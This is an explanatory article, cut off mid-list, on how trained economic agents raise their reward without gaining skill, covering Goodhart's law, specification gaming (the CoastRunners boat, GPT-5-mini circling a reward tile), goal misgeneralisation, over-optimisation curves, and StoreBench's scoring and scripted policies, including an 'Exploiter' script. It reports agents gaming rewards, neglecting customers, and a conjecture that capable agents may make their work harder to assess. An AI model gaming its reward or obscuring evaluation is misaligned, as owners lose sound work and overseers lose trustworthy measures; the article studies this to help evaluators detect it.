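# When reward rises but economic skill does not: how trained agents diverge and how evaluators can tell

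## What is rewarded, what is wanted, and how they can differ

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and changes its behaviour to increase that reward. Developers use this method to train agents that run simulated shops, trade in markets or do office work. The reward for these agents usually represents money made or tasks done well, but it can rise while the agent gets no better at the work, and sometimes while it gets worse.

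Suppose an agent runs a small shop, and its reward each day is that day's change in cash. Buying stock lowers the reward at once, and selling the stock raises it only later. Many training methods give later rewards less weight. If each day of delay takes off 2 per cent, a $100 order that brings in $110 ten days later counts as −100 + 0.98¹⁰ × 110, or about −$10, although the shop makes $10 on it. Training then pushes the agent to sell what is on the shelves and stop reordering, so its score rises while the shop runs out of goods. In *StoreBench*, which presents a simulated online shop for testing and training agents, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) warn that raw cash flow would teach an agent trained with such discounting to "milk the shelf and starve restocks". They note that the problem goes away without discounting, because the daily rewards in their shop add up to the final result.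 Other faults in a reward can have the same effect. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) trained an agent on single onion orders in SMB Bench, their simulated produce wholesaler, and saw its reward rise while the 90-day value of the business fell.

### Reward, policy and proxy

The reward is the number that training pushes an agent to increase. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A programmer can write a policy by hand ("reorder when fewer than ten are left"), or training can produce one, in which case it gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. Training looks for a policy with a high expected total,

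J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is the discount factor, 0.98 in the shop above. In practice the agent makes many attempts, and the training algorithm makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. Nothing in the formula refers to what the shop's owner wanted, except so far as the owner's wishes found their way into the r's.

The reward given to an agent rarely captures everything its designers want. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that in practice it is often better to treat the reward as a proxy for the true objective than as the objective itself. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, as an exam mark is for knowledge of a subject. Students who know more usually get higher marks, but a student under enough pressure can raise their mark by cheating,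 without learning anything.

### What counts as economic competence

Evaluators cannot observe skill directly, so a usable definition must be based on the agent's observable behavior. Economic competence is the ability to produce economic value by permitted means in conditions beyond those the agent was trained in.

The definition includes value because a model can write sensibly about a business and still run it badly. Bansal and colleagues checked 136 cases in which a fully trained model had written its own forecast of demand for a product. In 107 of them, the model then stocked less than 60 per cent of what it had forecast. Testing only the written forecasts would not have revealed this.

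Only permitted means count, because a shop can also raise its profit by withholding refunds or deceiving suppliers. Such profit is mostly taken from somebody else, and it may turn into a loss when the fraud is discovered. The law and the owner's instructions determine what is permitted, so an evaluator has to write the rules down before looking at the accounts.

Unfamiliar conditions can greatly change how a trained agent behaves, as they did with the agent that Bansal and colleagues trained. In one simulated business, a cheap supplier began to deliver late and cancel orders, and the agent cut that supplier's share of its purchases from 63.8 to 46.6 per cent. In a second business, the cheap supplier failed in the same way, but the reliable alternatives took two days to deliver instead of one, and the failing supplier's share rose from 66.8 to 74.6 per cent. Anyone who had seen only the first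 business would have concluded that the agent knew how to handle a bad supplier.

A competence measure is a measurement of skill that the evaluator keeps out of the reward. Like the reward, it is only a proxy. Profit over 90 days, for example, leaves out the damage from a buyer who short-changes customers in the last weeks, because that damage falls after day 90. Bansal and colleagues deal with this by deducting a reserve for lost future orders, which covers 28 days at 30 per cent of the price. That choice is reasonable, but another accountant could defend a different one. Keeping the measure out of the reward also doesn't fully protect it, because a developer who trains twenty agents and keeps the one with the best competence score has made that score a target.

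### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these cases came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for a more manageable intermediate target. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, his paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney contains the first reference to "Goodhart's Law", the idea that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it to control something. Goodhart meant the law as a joke and based it on limited observation rather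 than theory.

A real correlation can break down when someone uses it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices births follow sales of wedding rings and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. The correlation depended on how people behaved when ring sales were unrestricted, and couples can marry or have children without a ring. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

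Machine learning researchers adopted the idea in the 2010s. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, list Goodhart's law among the sources of reward hacking. It applies when a designer picks an objective that seems to correlate closely with doing the task, and strong optimisation breaks the correlation. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, later defined reward hacking formally. Goodhart himself returned to the subject in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who alter the data an algorithm uses to make predictions about them. Here, Goodhart's law means that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once people or agents optimise it. This is only a tendency, and many rewards work well enough for their purpose.

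### The boat race

Reward gaming, often called specification gaming or reward hacking in the literature, means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the classic case, which involves the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the race and trained an agent on them. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

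*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the fault to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping makes learning easier because an untrained agent rarely finishes a race by chance. But unless the extra rewards have a particular mathematical form, they can change which policy is best. Here the learning algorithm worked as intended, but the extra rewards made circling a better policy than racing.

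*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models on a version of the boat race, one of a set of small grid puzzles turned into text. Each puzzle has two scores, a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In the boat puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single reward tile and scored 12.66 on the hidden measure, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.42. This is a weak example of gaming, because GPT-5-mini also earned less of the ordinary reward, 9.43 against 24.07. A clearer example is another puzzle, with a shortcut through a hazardous area, in which GPT-5-mini collected 28.09 in reward but only 13.39 on the hidden score.

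These were all finished models, and comparing them can show that gaming happens but not that training on the reward in question caused it. Showing the cause requires following the same agent through training. Çağatan and Zhao did this with smaller open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that optimising the reward widened the gap between the two scores.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

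"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and the remedy for one may have no effect on another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which often occur together.

The regressional variant arises from noise alone. Suppose a fund tries out 200 trading rules and keeps the one with the highest profit last year. Measured profit M is the rule's true merit G plus luck, so choosing the highest profit selects for both. If merit and luck each follow a bell curve, the expected share of merit in a rule's lead over the average is σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_L²), where σ_G² is the variance of merit across the rules and σ_L² is the variance of luck. If the two variances are equal, a rule that beat the average by ten percentage points last year should beat it by about five next year. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.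 Selection is still useful, because the winner is probably better than average.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the business into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Across 485 runs of nine models, Bansal and colleagues found that buyers who bought more produce tended to earn more, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But all nine models bought 5 to 42 per cent less than a simple fixed rule would have, so the correlation comes entirely from buyers who were ordering too little. An agent rewarded for each kilogram it bought would soon leave that range and buy more than it could sell before the produce rotted.

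The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a shop's loyalty card holders may spend more than other customers because people who already like the shop are more likely to sign up. An agent rewarded for new cards can hand one to every passer-by, which raises the number of cards without increasing spending.

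Adversarial failures involve another party with aims of its own. If a purchasing agent orders from whichever supplier has the best record of on-time delivery, and suppliers report their own delivery times, some suppliers will start to report late deliveries as on time. The agent may be honest and still order from the wrong suppliers.

### Rival explanations for a rising reward

An evaluator may see reward rise during a training run while the competence measure stays flat or falls. There are several possible explanations, of which gaming is the most obvious, and more than one can be true of the same run.

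If the agent is gaming the reward, its gain depends on a loophole and should disappear when the loophole is closed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, therefore asks researchers who report gaming to state whether the behaviour persists after they have closed the loophole. Deciding what counts as a loophole is harder. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block over instead of stacking it. They compare this with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways of getting a high score, and they know of no objective way to separate the two kinds. The distinction depends on what the designer wanted. In business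 that will often be contentious, since managers may disagree about whether a tactic is sharp practice or good trading.

Luck can raise a reward without any change in skill, and it can also make the competence measure less precise. On a business not used in training, Bansal and colleagues' agent did $1,489 per quarter better after training than before, with a standard error of $1,133. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five.

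A third possibility is that the agent learns a habit that works only in training conditions, even if the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in a simple grid game to collect apples and avoid monsters. It gained a point for each apple and lost one each time it collided with a monster. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no points. Training games lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem. A shop agent trained only on rising demand could similarly learn to order heavily even when demand is not rising.

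*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) describes agents that keep their abilities in new surroundings but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Such an agent can do more damage than one that just breaks down. A shop agent that freezes in an unfamiliar market loses some sales, whereas one that competently places the wrong orders can use up the firm's cash.

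The competence measure may also be wrong. One of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles tests whether an agent lets its operators interrupt it, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden score of 41.27 on it. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to pick up and walked into it by accident. Scoring rules can also change which agent appears better. On the business that Bansal and colleagues used to choose their settings, the trained agent beat the untrained one by $1,203 per quarter, but only because one quarter that the untrained agent failed to complete was counted as a $25,000 loss. Among completed quarters, the untrained agent was ahead by $859. Neither gap is large relative to its standard error.

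Finally, the agent may have improved in a way that the competence measure is too coarse or too noisy to detect. The wholesaler's agent can place a standing order to buy missing goods at the local market, at about two and a half times the wholesale price, so that restaurants get their full deliveries. In the unseen business, it cancelled this order an average of 5.8 times per quarter before training and once per quarter afterwards. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. This looks like a real gain in consistency, though twelve quarters is a small sample. The gain hardly showed in profit, partly because the agent, though more reliable in filling orders, still kept too little stock and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same business.

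## Why reward and skill rise together and then part

An agent trained on an imperfect reward often gets better at the work before it gets worse. An untrained shop agent makes mistakes that lower its reward and hurt the business, such as leaving popular goods out of stock, so correcting them improves both. Once it has corrected those mistakes, the remaining ways to raise the reward may hurt the business.

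### Hackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, that proxy is safe as long as the robot always or never cleans a given room. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning both other rooms. The two-room proxy also stops being safe if the robot can clean a room on some days and not others. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, earns more reward than one that cleans only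 the kitchen every day, although it does a tenth of the useful work.

The general theorem extends this to almost every proxy. Suppose the available policies include some policy and every policy with slightly different probabilities. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The condition on policies holds for the set of all stochastic policies (those that assign probabilities to actions), the set of policies that score close to the best possible, and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so ignoring bad or erratic policies doesn't help.

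A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each action times how often the policy takes it there. If two rewards weight the actions differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change.

With a finite list of policies, the agent may have no such change available. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and does not score them all the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. For a fund choosing among 200 fixed trading rules, the theorem guarantees that an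 unhackable proxy exists, but not that last year's profit is one.

Hackability is also a weak warning, because it means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

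A related problem arises in business simulators, where an agent can have the right reward but the wrong picture of the market. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the impossibility result also applies here. With the same broad sets of policies, any simulator that ranks policies differently from reality will rank some pair in the opposite order. In this case, even a finite list of policies brings no general guarantee. Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. With a daily reward between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, the effective horizon is 50 days and the maximum total reward is 50. To rule out reversals larger than 5 on both sides, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next can be off by at most about 0.2 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance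 still set at a tenth of the maximum, the limit is 1.2 percentage points. These are worst cases, and a particular simulator may do much better.

### The geometry of the turn

Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not address when in training reward and skill begin to diverge. Karwowski and colleagues use the same weighted sum in a geometric argument that explains why the two rise together before they diverge.

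They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later times less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy. In a shop with two situations (full shelves and low shelves) and two actions (order and wait), there are four frequencies, but only two can vary independently, so the points for all policies lie in a flat, two-dimensional region. In larger problems the region has more dimensions, but it always has flat sides and corners, and every corner is a policy that never randomises.

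The calculation first removes any part of each reward that no policy can affect. It then represents the reward as the direction in this space in which its total rises fastest. The angle between two rewards' directions measures how differently they rank policies. At 0 degrees the rankings are identical, and at 180 degrees they are reversed.

Training moves the point roughly in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest. In the middle of the region, that is the proxy's own direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, the true reward must rise too. For example, if the angle is 60 degrees, each step that raises the proxy by 1 raises the true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5.

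Eventually the point reaches the edge of the region. The shop agent, for instance, cannot reduce its order frequency below zero. It can still raise the proxy by moving along the edge, but this changes its direction. Suppose the edge slants 45 degrees from the proxy's direction, on the side away from the true reward. Each step now raises the proxy by cos 45°, or 0.71, so the reward curve rises only slightly more slowly. But the movement is 105 degrees from the true reward, which falls by 0.26 per step. With a better proxy, 30 degrees from the true reward, the movement would be at 75 degrees and the true reward would keep rising by 0.26 per step.

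The path may meet many edges, and each one turns it further from the proxy's direction. Each turn adds a risk that the true reward will start to fall, so longer optimisation is more dangerous and a proxy at a small angle to the true reward is safer.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the turn is by computing policies for small artificial problems, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 situations. They drew true rewards at random and made each proxy by blending a true reward with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, counting drops of any size. This rate can't be used to predict how often the turn happens in business, where people design rewards with some care and agents optimise much less thoroughly. But the results show that the turn can happen without a clever agent or an adversary, and that most imperfect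 proxies in these problems did not produce it.

They also found smaller drops in agents that gave less weight to the future. In the shop example, discounting made the agent stop reordering. The two results are compatible because their experiments discounted the true reward in the same way as the proxy, whereas the shop's owner cares about undiscounted profit.

### What early stopping costs

If the true reward rises before it falls, a developer could stop training at the turn. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for this that does not require seeing the true reward, only a limit θ on its angle from the proxy. The developer divides each gain in the proxy by the distance that the policy moved to get it, and stops when

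gain ÷ distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction).

In the example above, the proxy's direction has length 1 and θ is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 0.87. In the first stretch, the proxy rises by 1 per step, so training continues. At the edge, the gain drops to 0.71, which is below the threshold, and the rule stops training just before the true reward would have fallen. If the developer knew that the angle was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would be 0.5 and training would rightly continue past the edge.

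The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of problem. This is because it protects against the worst true reward within the permitted angle, and the actual one is usually less unfavourable. In the same example, a true reward 60 degrees from the proxy on the other side would be only 15 degrees from the slide along the edge, so stopping would have lost a gain of 0.97 per step.

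The rule also depends on θ. If the true reward lies outside the limit it sets, the agent may do as badly as it would with no rule. Computing a policy's action frequencies is difficult outside small problems. The paper suggests estimating them from sample runs, which can take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

### The over-optimisation curve

The best-known measurements of the turn in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studied models that learn from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgments were too expensive for the thousands of measurements needed, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised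 language models against those, and tracked the scores from both the large and the smaller reward models.

To measure how far training had moved a model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = E[ln(π(x)/π₀(x))],

where the average is over outputs x that the trained policy produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the trained one favours outputs that the starting one rarely gave. If an agent used to reorder with probability 0.5 and now does so with probability 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Over a hundred such decisions it adds up to about 37.

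Gao and colleagues took the square root of this divergence as their distance d. For reinforcement learning, they found that the true score followed

R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the reward model, and R = 0 is the score before training. Take a = 1 and b = 0.3 as an illustration. The true score peaks at about 3.1 when d is near 10.3, and returns to zero near d = 28, where the agent is no better than when it started. Most of the gain comes early: at d = 5, less than halfway to the peak, the score is already 2.6. The peak is also fairly flat, so a noisy measurement could easily miss it. Whatever the values of a and b, the formula puts the return to zero 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

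Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since the optimised answers become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the benefit of periodically retraining the reward model on fresh data. With k equal rounds, the true score at distance d rises by b·d·ln k. In the illustration, two rounds would raise the score at d = 10.3 from 3.1 to 5.2. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in each round, which the researchers did not test.

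Later work has found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula predicted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that over-optimisation persists across reinforcement learning, these direct methods and picking the best of several answers.

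The 2022 work left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Beyond K ≈ ln(pM), further optimisation has nothing left to gain from the data and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The logarithm makes this a slow return on data. If the best achievable gain is proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent.

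Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best true score grew about as slowly as predicted. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and left training a policy to future work.

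These measurements all come from single written answers scored by a learned reward, but an agent running a simulated shop usually gets its reward from a formula applied to the accounts. If that formula leaves out customer refunds, more preference data cannot fix it. Nobody has shown that the same curve describes months of linked business decisions either. An evaluator can expect gains to slow and perhaps reverse, but has no basis for reusing the values of a and b fitted to a chatbot.

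### Effort moves to what the reward measures

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in human workers. They modelled an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the employee shifts effort to them from the rest. This result depends on how the tasks compete for effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that tasks are substitutes when effort on one makes effort on another harder, and complements when it makes it easier. A salesperson who spends all day on calls has less time for after-sales service, but learning the product well helps with both.

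*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI agents. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among tasks, each with diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the reward, rather than the owner's real priorities, drives the agent. If a task is worth w to the owner and has weight r in the reward, the agent gives it weight λr + (1 − λ)w. A task that the reward leaves out has r = 0, so the agent gives it only (1 − λ)w.

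Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between selling and after-sales service. Both matter equally to the owner, and the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. The owner would choose five hours each, for a total value of 4.47. If the reward measures only sales, with r = 1, and λ is 0.5, the agent spends eight hours selling and two on service. Compared with the owner's choice, sales quality is 26 per cent higher and total value is 5 per cent lower. If λ is 0.9, the agent spends about six minutes on service, and the differences grow to 41 per cent and 23 per cent.

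The example also shows how reward and skill can rise together. If training doubled the agent's capacity to 20 hours' worth of work while raising λ from 0 to 0.9, sales quality would almost double and total value would still rise by 9 per cent. The agent would be better overall, but by much less than the rise in its reward would imply, and its service would be far worse. Geometrically, the limit on hours is one of the edges. An agent can use spare hours to sell more without neglecting anyone, but once it has none left, it has to take the time from service.

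Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured task never gets more effort than the owner would choose, and gets strictly less when all tasks respond to effort in the same way. They also prove that as an agent gains tools, the share of things an evaluator can check falls towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This is because the evaluator has to check each tool and each pair of tools that interact. Ten tools that all interact give 55 things to check, and forty give 820. An evaluator who runs five checks per tool covers 91 per cent of them in the first case and 24 per cent in the second.

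The paper then concludes that the distortion grows without bound, but this does not follow from its model. In the square-root example extended to many equally valuable tasks, with λ at 0.9, the owner loses 23 per cent of the possible value when the reward measures half the tasks and 42 per cent when it measures a tenth. The loss falls to about 4 per cent when the reward measures one task in a thousand, because so few measured tasks can draw only a little effort away from the rest. The paper offers an intuition but no proof for its claim that better coverage and better-internalised goals reinforce each other.

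A single score that added up every task at the owner's own weights would lead the agent to split its effort exactly as the owner wants, so they are also too quick to argue that one number cannot control many kinds of quality. A single score fails when it leaves things out or weights them wrongly, and long-run profit leaves out less than daily sales does.

Wang and Huang also offer two conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to assess. The second is that over some range, a more capable agent could therefore leave its owner worse off. Both assume that evaluation does not improve as agents grow more capable, and both depend on a mathematical condition that Wang and Huang have not verified in general.

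### Sudden falls

Experiments have shown that greater capability can lower the true reward, though the agents exploited gaps in the reward rather than obstructing evaluation. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty proxy rewards. They varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions, how clearly it could observe its surroundings and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to hacking in five of the nine settings tested.

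In some cases the change was abrupt. The agent behaved more or less as intended up to a certain level of capability, then switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. The geometric picture suggests one reason for them. With the strongest optimisation, the best policy is at a corner of the region, and a small change can make a distant corner the best one. Good results from smaller agents, or from earlier in training, therefore give evaluators limited assurance about the next result, because a shop agent that cannot yet work out how to delay refunds will pass every test for delaying them.

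Gao and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Their language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly the same for both. But two model sizes are too few to settle the question, and the settings differ, since answering a prompt gives a model less room to discover a new strategy than controlling traffic does. For business agents, which can combine many actions over time, it is safer to assume that new abilities may bring new ways to game the reward.

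### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers often try to keep reward and skill from parting by using regularisation, which subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for moving away from a policy they trust. For language models, the penalty is usually the KL divergence from the model before reinforcement learning.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that this can work because designers choose a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. The paper therefore defines a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a trusted base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. This definition gives an evaluator a quantity to measure and a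 clear threshold, which Skalse and colleagues' definition does not.

From it, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. Their measure of drift is the chi-squared divergence χ². To compute it, take the ratio of how often the trained and base policies reach each situation and action, subtract one, square the result, and average over the base policy's behaviour. If G is the gain in the proxy, and each reward is measured in standard deviations under the base policy, a bound of this kind is

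true gain ≥ (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19. If the agent drifted further to get the same gain and χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the agent may be worse than the policy it started from. A rise in the proxy therefore guarantees a rise in true reward only if the agent did not drift too far to get it.

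This measure compares the situations the agent ends up in, whereas the usual penalty compares only its choices in each situation. A shop agent that cancels one standing order has changed a single decision, but may spend the next month with empty shelves. Squaring also makes unfamiliar situations count for more. If a situation made up 1 per cent of the base policy's experience and makes up 10 per cent of the trained agent's, it adds 0.81 to the chi-squared divergence and 0.23 to the KL divergence.

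In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model, penalties based on situations led to a higher true reward than penalties based on choices. In some environments, the usual penalty was hard to tune so that it both prevented hacking and allowed real improvement. Gao and colleagues had also found little benefit from the KL penalty, which acted like early stopping. The agent ended up at a shorter distance, but its true score at that distance was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

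How useful regularisation is depends on how good the base policy is. If a wholesaler starts from a policy that always orders too little, a penalty for drifting from it will keep the agent close to that mistake. The correlation can also mislead if it holds only while everyone orders too little, as the link between purchases and earnings did among Bansal and colleagues' buyers.

### What the evaluator cannot see

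All of these results use a quantity that depends on the true reward. The stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between the true reward and the proxy, the bound for regularisation requires the correlation between them, and the over-optimisation curve requires measurements of the true score. Gao and colleagues could plot where the true score starts to fall because they used another model's scores as the true reward. They point out that real use adds a further gap, between what human raters prefer and what people want.

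The reward curve alone cannot show whether the true reward is rising or falling. In the geometric example, two possible true rewards lay 60 degrees from the proxy, one on each side. An agent sliding along the edge would produce the same rewards, actions and distance from its starting policy in both cases, but one true reward would be falling by 0.26 per step and the other rising by 0.97. An evaluator could not determine from any analysis of the training run which of the two the owner had in mind.

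Settling that requires some outside measurement of the work. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but more trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgment. For a shop, an experienced manager could compare a few dozen policies that the proxy also scores. Those policies would have to include some like the ones training is likely to reach, because the manager and the proxy could agree about ordinary shopkeeping but disagree about the strange strategies that a strongly optimised agent may find.

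## Testing the reward before training

The simplest way to test a reward before training is to write a few policies by hand, some sensible and some not, and see how each one scores. If a policy that neglects the business scores as well as one that looks after it, training will probably produce an agent that neglects it too, and the developer can correct the reward before paying for a training run.

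*StoreBench* describes this kind of testing in detail. Its agent manages Ostrelle, a fictional online clothing store, for 30 to 45 days in eleven tasks and for a full year in a twelfth. It has 29 tools for jobs such as shipping orders, refunding returns, setting prices and buying stock. Almost every tool call uses one operation, and in the shorter tasks the agent gets 11 to 20 operations per half-day window. Unused operations do not carry over, so an agent that reads more reports ships fewer orders. Most tasks also include a problem, such as the failure of the biggest supplier or an unannounced fall in demand.

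### What the score contains

The score runs from 0 to 1 and has three parts:

score = 0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity.

Business measures how much the store's net assets grew. Growth is easier in some tasks than in others, so the researchers set 0 at the growth achieved by a script that attends every window and does nothing, and 1 at the growth achieved by the best script. If the do-nothing script loses $4,000 and the best script gains $16,000, an agent that gains $6,000 scores 0.5. Growth below this range scores 0, and growth above it scores 1.

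Reliability is the average of the share of orders shipped on time and the share of returns handled. It penalizes an agent that makes money by neglecting customers. Continuity is the share of the task's windows that the agent attended, and it removes the incentive to stop early with a good balance. If the agent in the example ships 90 per cent of orders on time, handles 70 per cent of returns and attends every window, it scores 0.35 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.61.

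The weights are a matter of judgment. When the researchers recalculated the model rankings with more weight on reliability, and again with business alone, the top four places and the last place stayed the same. That is reassuring about the rankings but less so about training, because the weights also determine how much of one part makes up for a loss in another. In the example, shipping another tenth of the orders late lowers reliability by 0.01, which an extra $290 of growth would offset. An agent that could earn more than that by shipping late, after paying the fines, would raise its score by doing so, whether or not the store's owner would accept the trade.

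### Six scripted policies

Scripts like these are reference policies, and evaluators judge an agent by comparing its score with theirs. *StoreBench* has six, and the table lists their average scores on the eleven shorter tasks.

| Policy | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | Takes no part in running the store | 0.000 |
| Absentee | Attends every window but never acts | 0.100 |
| Blast-list | Ships everything and decides nothing | 0.463 |
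| Rule-based | Works through a checklist | 0.638 |
| Smart-triage | Uses rules of thumb to choose what to do first | 0.764 |
| Exploiter | Uses every known exploit | 0.039 |

Blast-list scores 0.46 without making a single business decision, but a reader who hadn't seen the other scripts' scores might think a model with that score was halfway to competence. The researchers set the pass mark for each task roughly midway between the scores of the two best honest scripts, so blast-list never passes.

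They accept a task only if the scripts' scores pass four checks, called gates. They apply the gates separately for each random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random draws.

1. The two scripts that use judgment, rule-based and smart-triage, must outscore blast-list and the scripts that do not trade.
2. The better of the two must beat blast-list by a minimum margin. One draft task, skeleton-crew, failed here because shipping everything earned more than triage did. The researchers rebalanced the task and left the gate as it was.
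3. The pass mark must be far enough from the neighbouring scripts' scores that random variation does not decide who passes.
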